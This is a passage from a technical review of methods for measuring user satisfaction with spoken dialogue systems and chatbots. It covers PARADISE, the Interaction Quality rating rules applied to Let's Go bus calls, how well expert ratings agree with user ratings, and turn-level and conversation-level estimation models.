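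That may be right, but chance could also have played a large part. The researchers chose from 25 candidate measures, some of them closely related, with only about 70 users in each experiment. A slightly different group of users could easily have produced a different selection. Either way, a developer who applied the first formula to the new dialogue manager would have been relying on measures that no longer predicted satisfaction. The weights did not carry over here after a single component changed, although they had carried over well between the two systems in the AT&T study.

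### Does the survey measure one thing?

PARADISE calculates the weights of its predictors from data, but it weights every answer in the satisfaction survey equally by assumption. Hone and Graham objected that adding up the answers makes sense only if there is evidence that they all measure the same thing. Otherwise, they wrote, the total is meaningless, because "one cannot simply add chalk to cheese." They also found no reports of how reliable the existing questionnaires were.

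Hone and Graham illustrate the danger of averaging answers with another questionnaire. In a large experiment, its averaged answers showed no overall difference between versions of a system with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy. The answers to Hone and Graham's own questionnaire fell into six groups rather than one. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, likewise found that researchers had put together most such measures ad hoc, including those for PARADISE, and had rarely validated them.

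One defence of the total score is that people who like a system tend to praise everything about it, so the sum reflects their general attitude. Some evidence supports this. Hone and Graham themselves cite a study of speech systems in which each of twelve rating scales correlated highly with an overall rating of acceptability. In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's experiment with 76 users, the number of "no data" replies was the strongest predictor of five separate answers, including whether the system was easy to understand and whether it had understood the user. A human was interpreting what users said, so their answers probably reflected general disappointment at not getting their forecast.

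Another possible defence is that a total can be useful even if its parts measure different things, as with an overall exam mark. But then someone has to justify the weights, and nobody had done so for the survey.

Smeele and Waals provide the most direct test, since they used seven of the eight questions. They looked for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and checked which answers any logged measure could predict. For each question, the table shows their results next to the group of statements in Hone and Graham's questionnaire with the most similar wording.

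| Survey question | Closest group in Hone and Graham | Group in Smeele and Waals | Could logged measures predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the system easy to understand? | None | B | No |
| Did it understand what you said? | Accuracy | A | Yes |
| Was it easy to find what you wanted? | Cognitive demand | A | Yes |
| Was the pace appropriate? | Speed | Neither | No |
| Did you know what you could say? | Habitability | B | No |
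| How often was it slow to reply? | Speed | Not asked | Not asked |
| Did it work the way you expected? | Accuracy | A | Yes |
| Would you use it regularly? | Likeability | A | Yes |

Four of the survey's eight questions belong together and seem to reflect whether the system worked. The others cover matters that the logs did not capture, such as the clarity of the voice, which makes the total a weaker measure of whether the system worked. A caller who found the system clear but inaccurate can have the same total as one who found it accurate but confusing. This grouping is based on only 63 people calling one system, so other systems may well produce a different one.

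Two of the five Communicator statements correspond to questions whose answers could not be predicted from the logs for Irene, so some of the unexplained variance in Communicator may come from the survey rather than from a poor choice of predictors. The choice of questions can also raise R². Irene's 63% is for a total that included an overall grade out of ten, which counts for about twice as much as any other answer and is among the predictable ones. Without the grade, the figure falls to 48%, and task success drops out of the formula. Smeele and Waals recommended including the grade because it improved the fit, but a total that is easier to predict isn't necessarily a better measure of satisfaction.

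Hajdinjak and Mihelič's solution was to add up only the answers relevant to the component under study. They chose those answers partly because the answers could be modelled well, so the better fit in their second experiment is not surprising. Hone and Graham wanted to replace such surveys with a properly tested questionnaire, but in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, Hone (2014) was still calling for a joint effort to turn their prototype into a validated tool that researchers could score.

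### What a modest R² allows

With an R² of 0.37, the Communicator formula's typical error was only about 21% smaller than if one had predicted the average rating for every call. This is because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share of the variance. For the 2001 formula, the reduction was about 15%.

With an R² of 0.37, the formula is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular conversation went well. If satisfaction scores, which range from 5 to 25, have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error is about 4 points. When the formula predicts a score of 15, the caller's actual score would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of being below 11 or above 19. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, the formula would identify the more satisfied of two random callers about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

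The formula predicts a system's average score more accurately than the score for a single call, because many individual errors cancel out. Over 70 calls, about as many as each system received in 2000, the typical error in the predicted average would be half a point. The formula can therefore show which of two systems callers prefer if the gap between their averages is large enough, even though it is nearly useless for a single call.

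The errors cancel only if they are unrelated to which system the person called. If one system has an unpleasant voice and the formula doesn't account for voices, the prediction will be too high for nearly all of its callers, and more calls won't help. Relying on a single predictor is even riskier. In 2001, one Communicator system completed 41% of its calls in full, including any car and hotel bookings. Another couldn't book cars or hotels, so it completed none in full, yet its callers were significantly more satisfied, perhaps partly because it misrecognized fewer sentences.

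Success and satisfaction are also weakly linked outside speech systems. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-analysis of correlations among usability measures*, combined data from 73 usability studies and found an average correlation of about 0.16 between effectiveness, such as how few errors people made, and satisfaction. A measure with that correlation explains, by itself, less than 3% of the variance in satisfaction.

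## Who should rate a conversation, the user or an observer?

PARADISE uses ratings from users, since only the person who took part knows how satisfied they were. But users give these ratings once, after the call, when it is too late for the system to change its strategy or transfer the caller to a human operator. Making those changes during the call, or finding the exchange that went wrong, requires someone to rate each exchange.

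Real callers can hardly rate every exchange. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) points out that they would have to press a key or speak a number each time, which would disrupt the conversation, make the call longer and more expensive, and perhaps put them off calling again. Many users ignore even a single question at the end. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot that held 160,210 conversations of three or more turns in a month on Amazon's Alexa Prize platform. The platform asked for a rating after each conversation, and users rated only 43% of them.

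Researchers have to choose between inviting users to a laboratory to carry out invented tasks and asking observers to rate recordings of real calls.

### Users who rate as they talk

Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009) ran a laboratory study, *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, in which 25 people looked for restaurants in the German city of Bochum by talking to what seemed to be an automatic system. A hidden operator played the system's prompts from a script, with misunderstandings at fixed points, so that everyone went through nearly the same five conversations. At each turn, users pressed a key to rate the dialogue so far on a five-point scale, and the operator waited for the rating before playing the next prompt.

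Users disagreed from the start, rating the first turn anywhere from 3 to 5. When the system misunderstood them, most lowered their rating, but some raised it, explaining in interviews afterwards that they liked how the system had responded, by offering help and rephrasing its question. Ratings quickly rose again once a problem was over. Engelbrecht and colleagues conceded that talking and rating at the same time might have interfered with each other, and that the situation was rather artificial.

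### Interaction Quality

In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) chose observers to rate conversations. Their expert raters, people with some knowledge of dialogue systems, went through a recorded call and scored it from 1 to 5 after each exchange. They called this score Interaction Quality rather than "user satisfaction" because only the user can determine user satisfaction.

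Schmitt and colleagues also saw an advantage in leaving users out. Users' ratings differ widely and partly reflect things like their attitude to machines, the synthetic voice or their surroundings. They expected experts to ignore these influences and concentrate on how the dialogue went. Expert ratings suit a developer choosing a confirmation strategy. But a company that wants to know whether customers will call again has to consider the voice too, because it will affect how customers feel about the call.

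Raters follow 16 rules. They should reflect the user's point of view as objectively as possible and keep the conversation so far in mind. The most important of the other rules say how the score may move:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Start of the call, up to and including the user's first input | 5 |
| Most exchanges | At most one point above or below the previous score |
| Hot anger or sudden frustration | Can fall by two points |
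| Obvious collapse, for example when a frustrated user suddenly hangs up | Can fall to 1 immediately |
| The user finds a better way of talking to the system, and it works | Can rise by up to two points |
| The call improves after a long poor stretch | Rises more slowly than usual |
| A consistently poor call ends with a reasonable result | Can rise |
| The user begins an independent query | Starts at the previous score, but the rater disregards the earlier history |

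Raters lower the score for a caller's anger only if they think the dialogue caused it, and they don't have to lower it when a caller asks for help. They can count a task as completed if the system tells the caller that the request is outside its scope, though a caller who still has no bus time may disagree.

Under the rules, raters base each score on the conversation up to that point, so the same system question can get a 5 early in a smooth call and a 2 after a string of errors. Engelbrecht and colleagues found some support for this in their users' ratings, which usually changed only gradually from turn to turn. But two of the rules fit those users poorly. Many did not start at 5, and users tended to forgive quickly, whereas raters have to let the score recover slowly. Schmitt and colleagues start every call at 5 because they assume callers begin with a positive attitude. They add that a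 statistical model could not predict any other starting point.

### A call to Let's Go

Schmitt and colleagues print a transcript of one call with low Interaction Quality. It comes from Let's Go, a telephone system built at Carnegie Mellon University that gave Pittsburgh bus times to the public. The caller wants to take the 28X to the airport at 7 a.m. the next day.

After the welcome message, the caller presses zero for help. The score is still 5, because this is the caller's first input. The caller then says "28X", and in exchange 7 the system asks whether "56C" is correct. The caller corrects it, but the system goes back to asking what it can do. It then asks three times whether the caller wants to leave at 11 p.m. and twice about 2 a.m., although the caller has mentioned neither. It also says twice that it has trouble with long sentences. If a rater deducts a point at every exchange,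 starting with the first misunderstanding, the score reaches 1 at exchange 10. The score can fall faster only under the exceptions for anger and collapse.

In exchange 19, the caller says "Leaving to airport." The system asks whether the caller is leaving from the airport, and the caller says yes. After that the conversation looks much better. The system asks for the destination and understands "airport". It has to ask for the date three times but gets the time right on the first attempt. In exchange 32, it announces that the departure and arrival stops are the same. The caller hangs up a few exchanges later without a bus time.

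Someone who judged exchanges 20 to 31 one at a time would find little wrong with most of them, but a rater who follows the rules will raise the score only slowly because the call has gone badly for so long. The rater may also know how the call ends. In a later round of rating, the online form showed the complete call, so a rater could see at exchange 20 that it would fail, twelve exchanges before the caller found out. Hindsight helps a developer find the exchange that ruined the call, but it makes the score a less accurate record of how the caller felt at the time.

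### How far do raters agree?

Three advanced students of computer science and engineering rated the 4,885 exchanges in 200 Let's Go calls from 2006. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was κ = 0.31, and their rank correlation was 0.72. Rank correlation measures how similarly two people order the exchanges from worst to best, whatever scores they use. So the raters largely agreed on which exchanges were better but often gave them different scores. One rater was more lenient and gave the lowest score 443 times, while the other two gave it 983 and 1,072 times.

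This κ counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. A weighted κ, which gives partial credit when the ratings are close, is 0.54 for the same calls.

Schmitt and colleagues wrote their rules because Higashinaka and colleagues had found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.32 between raters in an earlier study. The rules probably helped, but the earlier raters also had a different task, which was to judge text chats and conversations between people on seven-point scales for qualities such as smoothness and closeness. Some of the improvement is also automatic, because two raters who must start at 5 and usually move one point at a time can't be far apart in the opening exchanges, whatever they think of them.

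In 21% of exchanges, all three raters gave different scores, so there was no majority. Schmitt and colleagues therefore combined the scores by taking the median, the middle of the three. If two raters agree, the median is their score. If the raters give 1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, while the average rounds to 3, a score that nobody chose. On average, individual raters matched the median in 70% of exchanges and the rounded average in 61%.

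*A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus of the CMU Let's Go* (Schmitt, Ultes and Minker, 2012) presented the rated calls as a corpus called LEGO. *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus* (Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues) later added 201 calls from 2007, bringing the total to 401 calls and 9,638 exchanges. Three new raters followed the same rules and agreed about as well as the first three, with a weighted κ of 0.50 and a rank correlation of 0.69. The average score rose from 3.39 to 4.46, which Ultes and colleagues suggest may be because Let's Go had improved. But the raters had changed too, and individual raters differed so much in leniency that the scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the rise was due to the system.

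The wording of the scale also varies. The rules printed in 2011 describe a 3 as "fair" and a 5 as "excellent", but Ulm University's *Updated Parameterized & Annotated CMU Let's Go Database (LEGOv2)* describes a 3 as "unsatisfied" and a 5 as "satisfied". Four of the five LEGOv2 scores are therefore degrees of dissatisfaction, which matters when comparing them with ordinary satisfaction ratings.

The rules have also worked outside the university. In *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore applied them to 120 conversations from two commercial customer-service systems. Two people rated the same 20 conversations from each system, and the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.72 for one system and 0.66 for the other.

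### Do experts agree with users?

Experts can agree with each other and still misjudge how satisfied users are. To test whether they do, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker used a laboratory study in which 38 people made 128 calls to a version of Let's Go and rated their own satisfaction during the calls. Experts rated the same 2,897 exchanges. The weighted κ between users and experts was 0.5, and the rank correlation was 0.66. Experts agreed with users nearly as well as the raters of the LEGO corpus agreed with each other.

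Ultes and colleagues tested whether a program could learn from experts' scores and then predict users' scores. They trained five kinds of model on information from the system's log and measured their average recall. For each of the five possible scores, recall is the share of exchanges users gave that score for which the model predicted the same score. Average recall is the mean of these five shares, so a model that always gives the same score gets 0.20.

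| Trained on | Tested on | Average recall, five models | Rank correlation, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Users' ratings | 0.36 to 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Experts' ratings | Users' ratings | 0.34 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Experts' ratings | Experts' ratings | 0.38 to 0.55 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

Models trained on experts' ratings were worse at predicting the exact score a user gave. Estimating the user's satisfaction from both the predicted expert score and the estimate for the previous exchange did no better. Ultes and colleagues had hoped for better results, but they still recommend using experts in general.

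Their main argument is that the two kinds of rating are similar enough. The correlation of 0.66 probably overstates the similarity, because in the laboratory study both the users' and the experts' ratings started every call at 5 and could then only stay there or fall. This produces some correlation even if experts are poor at recognizing what annoys a particular user. A stricter test would compare only the final scores, one pair per call.

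Ultes and colleagues also argue that programs can predict experts' scores more accurately than users' scores. The last row of the table shows this, but it is a weak reason to prefer experts' scores. They are easier to predict because experts follow rules that keep their scores consistent, and those rules don't necessarily bring the scores closer to what users feel.

Convenience is a better argument for using expert raters. They can rate recordings of real calls without disturbing the callers, and advanced students are easy to find. But the evidence that experts agree with users comes from laboratory callers, who don't miss a bus if the call fails. Experts may be better or worse at judging the satisfaction of real callers, who might.

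Ultes and colleagues believe that most applications do not need users' own ratings, such as systems that use the score to adapt their behaviour during a call. That depends on what the score is used for. A system that transfers callers to a human operator when their satisfaction falls below 3 needs roughly the right number, and a model trained on experts' ratings predicts the user's exact score only about a third of the time. But if a developer wants a list of the worst exchanges, only their order matters. In four of the five comparisons, the model trained on experts' ratings had a slightly higher rank correlation with users' ratings than the model trained on users' ratings.

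The gap in recall may also be smaller than it looks. Ultes and colleagues apparently divided the data by exchange, so exchanges from the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring exchanges usually have similar scores, and a model trained on users' ratings can do better by learning how a particular user rated a call. The highest recall, 0.50, came from a method that learns many specialized rules and may be especially prone to this. The next best model trained on users' ratings reached 0.42.

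### Observers without rules

Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Ratings of Real Dialogue Participants from Artificial Data*, compared participants' ratings with those of observers who had no rules to follow. Eighteen people gave instructions to a virtual home assistant, such as to turn on the bedroom light in 15 minutes. A hidden human chose its responses. The assistant was chatty in some conversations and curt in others, and in some it deliberately misunderstood, for example by scheduling the light for 5 minutes instead. After each task, participants rated the assistant on seven scales from 1 to 7. The researchers then recruited 101 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate the conversations on the same scales.

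User and observer ratings had low correlations across the 186 conversations that had both. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for how natural the assistant was to 0.43 for its overall quality. The correlation for enjoyment, which an observer can only guess at, was 0.25.

Participants and observers also gave weight to different things. Misunderstandings correlated more strongly with participants' ratings of the assistant's intelligence (−0.65) than with observers' ratings (−0.50). A chatty style mattered more to observers, correlating at 0.54 with their ratings of how natural the assistant seemed, compared with 0.28 for participants.

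Georgila and colleagues fitted formulas to part of the data to predict each group's ratings of overall quality. When the assistant was curt, did not spell out what it had done and made no errors, the predicted rating was 5.8 for participants and 4.8 for observers. With misunderstandings, the predictions were 3.8 and 3.9. So the two groups rated bad conversations about the same, but participants rated good ones considerably higher. An observer may not be impressed to read that a light came on as requested, while the person who asked for it got what they wanted.

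Observers' ratings can still help somewhat in predicting participants' ratings. When the researchers tested the formulas on 48 other conversations, the typical error for overall quality was 1.64 points with the formula based on observers' ratings and 1.43 with the one based on participants' ratings, a difference that was not statistically significant. For naturalness, however, the errors were 1.86 and 1.09, and the observer-based formulas were also significantly less accurate for intelligence and friendliness.

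These correlations are well below the 0.66 for Interaction Quality, but the lack of rules is only one possible reason. The observers were not experts, they rated whole conversations, and most of the scales concerned the assistant's character, which Interaction Quality leaves out. The conversations were also short, so the ratings had no long decline from a shared starting score, which would have raised the correlation.

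### Differences between users

Observers may disagree with users partly because users disagree with each other. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, examined whether personality explains some of the disagreement among users. Their chatbot, which talked about subjects like films and pets, offered to tell users about a party. During the story, it asked questions such as whether they liked parties and whether they would have checked on a guest who looked sad. The researchers used the answers to estimate how extraverted and agreeable each user was.

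Of 760 users, 307 rated the conversation, and the researchers could score the personality of 195 of them. More agreeable users gave significantly higher ratings. More extraverted users also gave higher ratings, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.098). Together the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variance in ratings. This figure may be too low, because the story had just two questions about agreeableness and the answers to them were not very consistent. *Sounding Board*, with far more users, found that people who were more extraverted or more open to new experiences gave significantly higher ratings.

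Papangelis and colleagues think agreeable people probably just give higher ratings, but they did not check whether these users also had better conversations. The conversations may have been better, since a cooperative user can make up for a chatbot's weaknesses. A user's rating reflects both the quality of the conversation and the user's generosity, while an observer's rating should reflect only the quality.

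The study also shows how much an average rating can depend on who chooses to give one. Users who agreed to hear the story rated the conversation in 44% of cases and gave it 3.63 on average. Those who declined rated it in 32% of cases and gave it 3.0. If a new version of a chatbot attracts more of the first group, its average will rise even if the chatbot is no better. Developers can reduce this risk by assigning users to versions at random and checking that a similar proportion of users rate each version.

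Ratings can also depend on how a user's personality compares with the system's. In *Vibe Check* (2025), 150 people used a language-model agent to carry out tasks. Their ratings of its intelligence were weakly related to how much its personality differed from theirs, for example in extraversion. Observers can't reproduce this part of a rating unless they know the user.

In the restaurant experiment, everyone had nearly the same conversations, so Engelbrecht and colleagues could see such differences directly. Users who were comfortable with technology lowered their ratings less after a misunderstanding. This may be a problem for Interaction Quality, because its raters were computer science and engineering students, who may be more patient with a system's errors than the average bus passenger. Even a model that included users' attitudes, their two previous ratings and the latest error left 24%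 of the variance unexplained. Engelbrecht and colleagues concluded that researchers should predict the distribution of ratings across all potential users rather than one correct rating. A median of three experts' ratings can't provide this. For example, an expert score of 3 wouldn't show that half of all callers would give an exchange a 5 and the other half a 1.

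## Is a conversation's rating the sum of its turns?

Two invented calls to a bus information system each have ten exchanges. In both, the system misrecognizes the caller's words in three exchanges, and the caller ends up with the right bus time. The failures come in exchanges 2 to 4 of the early-trouble call and exchanges 8 to 10 of the late-trouble call.

PARADISE gives the two calls the same score because it uses totals for the whole call, which are identical here. Their Interaction Quality scores differ because expert raters give a score after each exchange, taking into account the conversation so far. The scores below fit the rating rules if the rater deducts a point for each failure and later restores a point at every second exchange.

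| Exchange | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-trouble call | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Late-trouble call | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |

The early-trouble call recovers and ends on a 5, while the late-trouble call ends on a 2. Yet the late-trouble call has the higher average because most of it went well. So a developer who has a score for every exchange still has to decide how to combine those scores into a judgement of the whole call.

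If users' overall ratings were the sum or average of their opinions of each turn, developers could rate turns separately and combine the ratings. They might also hope to work out from one overall rating which turns had raised or lowered it.

### Working back from one overall rating

Rating every utterance is slow and expensive. In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) therefore tried to infer each utterance's rating from a single rating of the whole conversation. They used two sets of Japanese text chats. In one set, people discussed animals with a program, and in the other, one person listened attentively to another. For each set, an annotator imagined being the user and rated whole chats from 1 to 7 on qualities such as smoothness and closeness. The annotator also rated the utterances in some chats so the researchers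 could check their predictions.

Their method uses hidden Markov models, which assume that unseen states produce the events we observe. Such a model has one set of probabilities for moving from state to state and another for the events each state produces. Here the events are dialogue acts, such as asking for a reason or expressing agreement.

The researchers sorted the chats into seven groups by overall rating and trained a small model on each group, with one state for each speaker. They then joined the seven models so that a path could lead from any state to any other. For a new chat, a standard algorithm finds the most probable path through the states, and each dialogue act gets the rating of the group its state came from. For example, if the path goes through states from groups 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, the five successive acts get those ratings.

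This simple version also had to rate greetings and other routine acts, which occur in both good and bad chats. So the researchers added an eighth model, trained on all the chats. When the path assigns an act to this model, the act keeps the rating of the one before it. In the most complex version, they also retrained the models together so that the eighth would account for the routine sequences.

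| Share of utterances with exactly the right rating | Animal chats | Listening chats |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simple version | 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Most elaborate version | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.26 |
| Model trained on ratings of utterances | 0.28 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

The simple version did worse than guessing. The elaborate version did better, but partly because it predicted the common ratings. When every rating is weighted equally, its average recall was only 0.16 to 0.20, compared with 0.14 for guessing. Recall was this low even though the same annotator judged both the whole chats and their parts, which should have made the parts easier to infer.

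An overall rating contains very little information about where a conversation went wrong. Three failures can fall in ten exchanges in 120 ways, and a rating of 3 is compatible with all of them. A model trained on overall ratings can only compare many conversations and find acts that are more common in the badly rated ones. But bad conversations also contain many harmless utterances, which all count as examples of a bad conversation in training. The model can also give the wrong act a low score. If a system apologizes after every error, its worst conversations will contain the most apologies, and the model will score apologies low along with the errors.

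The choice of predictors explains part of the poor result. Even the models trained directly on ratings of utterances had an average recall of only 0.22 to 0.24. When Schmitt and colleagues predicted Interaction Quality on a five-point scale, their average recall was 0.27 with dialogue acts alone and 0.61 with information from the speech recognizer instead. Overall ratings may therefore contain somewhat more information about individual turns than Higashinaka and colleagues could extract from dialogue acts.

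### Does the order of events matter to users?

Another study from 2010, *Estimation method of user satisfaction using N-gram-based dialog history model* by Hara, Kitaoka and Takeda, predicted only the overall rating, although Ultes and colleagues cite it as an attempt to derive ratings of turns from an overall rating. It is still relevant because users gave the ratings and because it tested whether the order of events helps to predict them.

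People installed a voice-controlled music player on their own computers, used it to do a set task, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Hara and colleagues analysed 449 users who completed the task and 69 who could not. For each satisfaction level, and for the failed sessions, they trained an N-gram model, which estimates how probable each dialogue act is given the few acts before it. They assigned a new session to the level whose model gave the session's sequence of acts the highest probability.

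This method assigned 34.4% of sessions to the correct one of six classes, while always predicting "4" would have been correct for 30%. The method easily identified failed sessions, in which users had played less than one song on average, compared with about 20 in the others. Across the five satisfaction levels, its average recall works out to 0.26, compared with 0.20 for chance.

Hara and colleagues then set an easier task, distinguishing the 38 users who gave a 1 from the 47 who gave a 5. The table shows how likely the model was to rank a random dissatisfied user as less satisfied than a random satisfied one. Guessing would give 0.5.

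| Length of sequence | System's acts only | User's acts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 act | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 acts | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 4 acts | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 7 acts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

A model of single acts uses only how often each act occurs, not the order. Longer sequences of acts helped a good deal, but only when they included both speakers. This makes sense because a user who says "stop" after a whole song may be content, while one who says it as soon as the song starts probably got the wrong song. With 85 users, each figure could easily be off by 0.05, but the improvement with both speakers included is large enough to take seriously.

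This is evidence against a simple sum, since the same acts in a different order can go with different ratings. But it does not settle the case of the two bus calls. An N-gram model uses only which acts follow which, so it represents three failures in a row in nearly the same way at the start of a call and at the end.

### Following the score through a call

Before large language models became the usual way to estimate satisfaction, researchers built several models that tracked a user's or rater's opinion from one exchange to the next. They trained these models on ratings of each exchange, so they didn't have to infer those ratings from an overall one.

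*Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models* (Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues, 2009) used the restaurant experiment in which 25 people rated the dialogue after each step. In the model, the hidden states are the five possible ratings, and the events include misunderstandings and how the system confirms what it has heard. At each turn, the model calculates the probability of each rating from the previous probabilities and the latest events.

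Suppose there are only two ratings, good and bad, and users keep their previous rating 90% of the time. Errors occur in 20% of the turns that users rate as good and in 60% of those they rate as bad. The model currently puts the probability of "good" at 80%. Allowing for the chance that the user's rating has changed lowers this to 74%, and an error then lowers it to 49%. An error-free turn raises it to 66%, and more such turns are needed to get back to 80%. Earlier turns therefore affect the model's estimate only through the previous rating, so an error has no further effect once that rating has recovered.

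Engelbrecht and colleagues tested the model on two new conversations rated by people from their laboratory. The model's average squared error was 0.073, less than half the 0.158 of a baseline that predicted the same spread of ratings at every turn. The test was small, and people had to label the errors and other events by hand.

Schmitt and colleagues wanted a model that could run during a call without such labelling. They used a support vector machine, a program that learns boundaries between classes of examples, to predict Interaction Quality in the Let's Go bus calls. With 20 measures taken automatically from the system's log, the model's average recall was 61.6%. It recognized 87% of the exchanges whose correct score was 5, but only 41% of those whose correct score was 2. A system meant to rescue failing calls needs to be most reliable for low scores, so Schmitt and colleagues advised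 against using the model in live systems yet.

The seven best predictors were all running counts or percentages, such as how often the recognizer had rejected the caller's words and how often the system had repeated a prompt. Together, they predicted about as well as all 20. Knowing whether the caller was angry, which a person had judged from the recordings, hardly helped.

The result shows that the scores depend heavily on what happened earlier in the call. But running counts are still totals. At exchange 5, they differ between the two invented calls because only one has had any failures. At exchange 10, they are the same, so a model limited to these seven predictors would give both calls the same score, although the rules give one a 5 and the other a 2. If such a model works well on Let's Go, it is probably because few calls recover fully from early trouble.

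A model can distinguish the calls at the end only if its input shows how recent the failures were. Schmitt and colleagues also included counts over the latest three exchanges, and later researchers at Ulm got the best results by looking back nine exchanges. But someone had to choose that number, and the best choice may differ for another system.

In *Interaction Quality Estimation Using Long Short-Term Memories*, Rach, Minker and Ultes (2017) used a recurrent neural network to learn from the call's history without handmade measures of it. The network reads the exchanges in order and passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. At each step it received information only about the current exchange, yet it did about as well as a support vector machine with 25 handmade measures of the call's history. Average recall was 0.548 for the network and 0.549 for the support vector machine. The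 network's score was right or one point off in 94% of exchanges, compared with 91% for the support vector machine. These figures are not directly comparable with the 61.6% from 2011, because the studies used different measures and test calls.

Rach and colleagues also tested how long a bad exchange affects later estimates. They replaced only the second exchange of each call with a random exchange that had a score of 1, then compared the network's estimates before and after the swap. The difference remained large until about exchange 9 and had clearly fallen by exchange 12. One bad exchange near the start therefore affected the estimates for roughly the next seven to ten exchanges, which agrees with the best handmade window of nine.

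Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, improved on all earlier estimators with a network that processes the exchanges both forwards and backwards. This network, too, learned the effect of history without hand-designed measures, and Ultes then used its estimates as a reward for training dialogue policies.

### Rating each reply on its own

At Amazon, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019). They argued that keeping track of the whole conversation makes rating harder and hides which turn was at fault. In their Response Quality scheme, raters score each reply from 1 to 5 by how well it satisfies the user's goal. Raters can use what the user says next, such as a repeated request, as a clue.

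Eight people used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to pursue 30 set goals. They rated each reply for half of the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Trained raters then judged the recordings the same way.

| | Each reply on its own | Interaction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between raters | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Correlation between raters and users | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The material probably explains much of the gap, so these figures may count less against running scores than they seem to. In six of the eight subject areas, such as music or weather, each request could stand alone. If someone asks for a song and then for the weather, raters can reasonably disagree about whether a wrong song should lower the score for a correct forecast. A bus caller has one aim throughout, and raters' scores for the Let's Go calls correlated at about 0.7.

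Even with reliable scores for single replies, we don't yet know how a user will rate the whole conversation. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, using 3,129 Alexa conversations. Experts scored every reply, and the users rated each whole conversation.

An earlier model from the same group used the average of the predicted reply scores, together with other measures of the conversation. Its predictions correlated at 0.63 with users' overall ratings. Bodigutla and colleagues suspected that users do not weigh every success and failure equally, so they built a network that learns how much weight to give each reply while predicting both the reply scores and the overall rating. Its predictions of the overall rating correlated at 0.70 with users' ratings.

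That does not prove that a plain average is wrong. Both figures have a margin of error of about 0.06, so the difference may be due to chance. The new network also received the wording of the requests and replies, which the earlier model did not. A similar network given the wording but no reply scores reached 0.66.

The learned weights were also nearly equal, at least in the examples that Bodigutla and colleagues published. In one, a 12-turn conversation about a film, the assistant plays the wrong soundtrack and then can't find a cinema showing the film. Equal weights would be 0.083 each. The network gave weights of 0.087 to 0.090 to the seven replies it scored as bad, and 0.073 to 0.079 to the five it scored as good. Using these weights instead of equal ones lowers the average predicted reply score only from 2.65 to 2.54.

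In this example, a reply's weight depended on how bad it was and hardly at all on when it came, so bad replies in the middle counted as much as those at the end. Weights like these would not distinguish a call with early trouble from one with late trouble. The network could still have used the order of the turns, because it also combined them into a summary of the whole conversation. The published weights do not show what that summary contributed.

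Failures can also differ in seriousness. In the film-booking conversations, misunderstanding the name of a cinema tended to get the lowest score, while misunderstanding an instruction such as "pick the fourth one" tended to get a 2. A formula that only counts failures does not capture this difference, whether or not their order matters.

### Did the rating rules create the effect of history?

Most of the evidence that earlier exchanges matter comes from Interaction Quality scores, and the rating rules make those scores change gradually and recover slowly. A model would therefore need the call's history to predict the scores even if callers forgot each error immediately.

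When Schmitt and colleagues fitted a linear formula like the one in PARADISE in their 2011 study, the number of turns so far had one of the largest weights. They attributed this to the fact that Interaction Quality starts at 5 on every call, so low scores can only come later. Under the usual limit of one point per exchange, a call needs at least four exchanges to fall from 5 to 1. A model can therefore rule out low scores early in a call without any information about what the caller experienced.

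The same objection applies to the swap test. The network learned that a bad exchange affects scores for seven to ten exchanges, but it learned this from raters who had to let scores recover slowly. This result agrees with the window of nine but doesn't independently confirm it, because researchers found that window using the same rated calls.

Ratings by users are a better test. In the restaurant experiment, the instruction to rate the dialogue so far encouraged users to consider its history, but they could change their rating by any amount. Their ratings still usually changed gradually, though they recovered faster than the rules for experts would allow. Such users would probably be satisfied again by the end of the early-trouble call, while the late-trouble call would end before their ratings could recover. The two calls would then end with different scores even without the rules.

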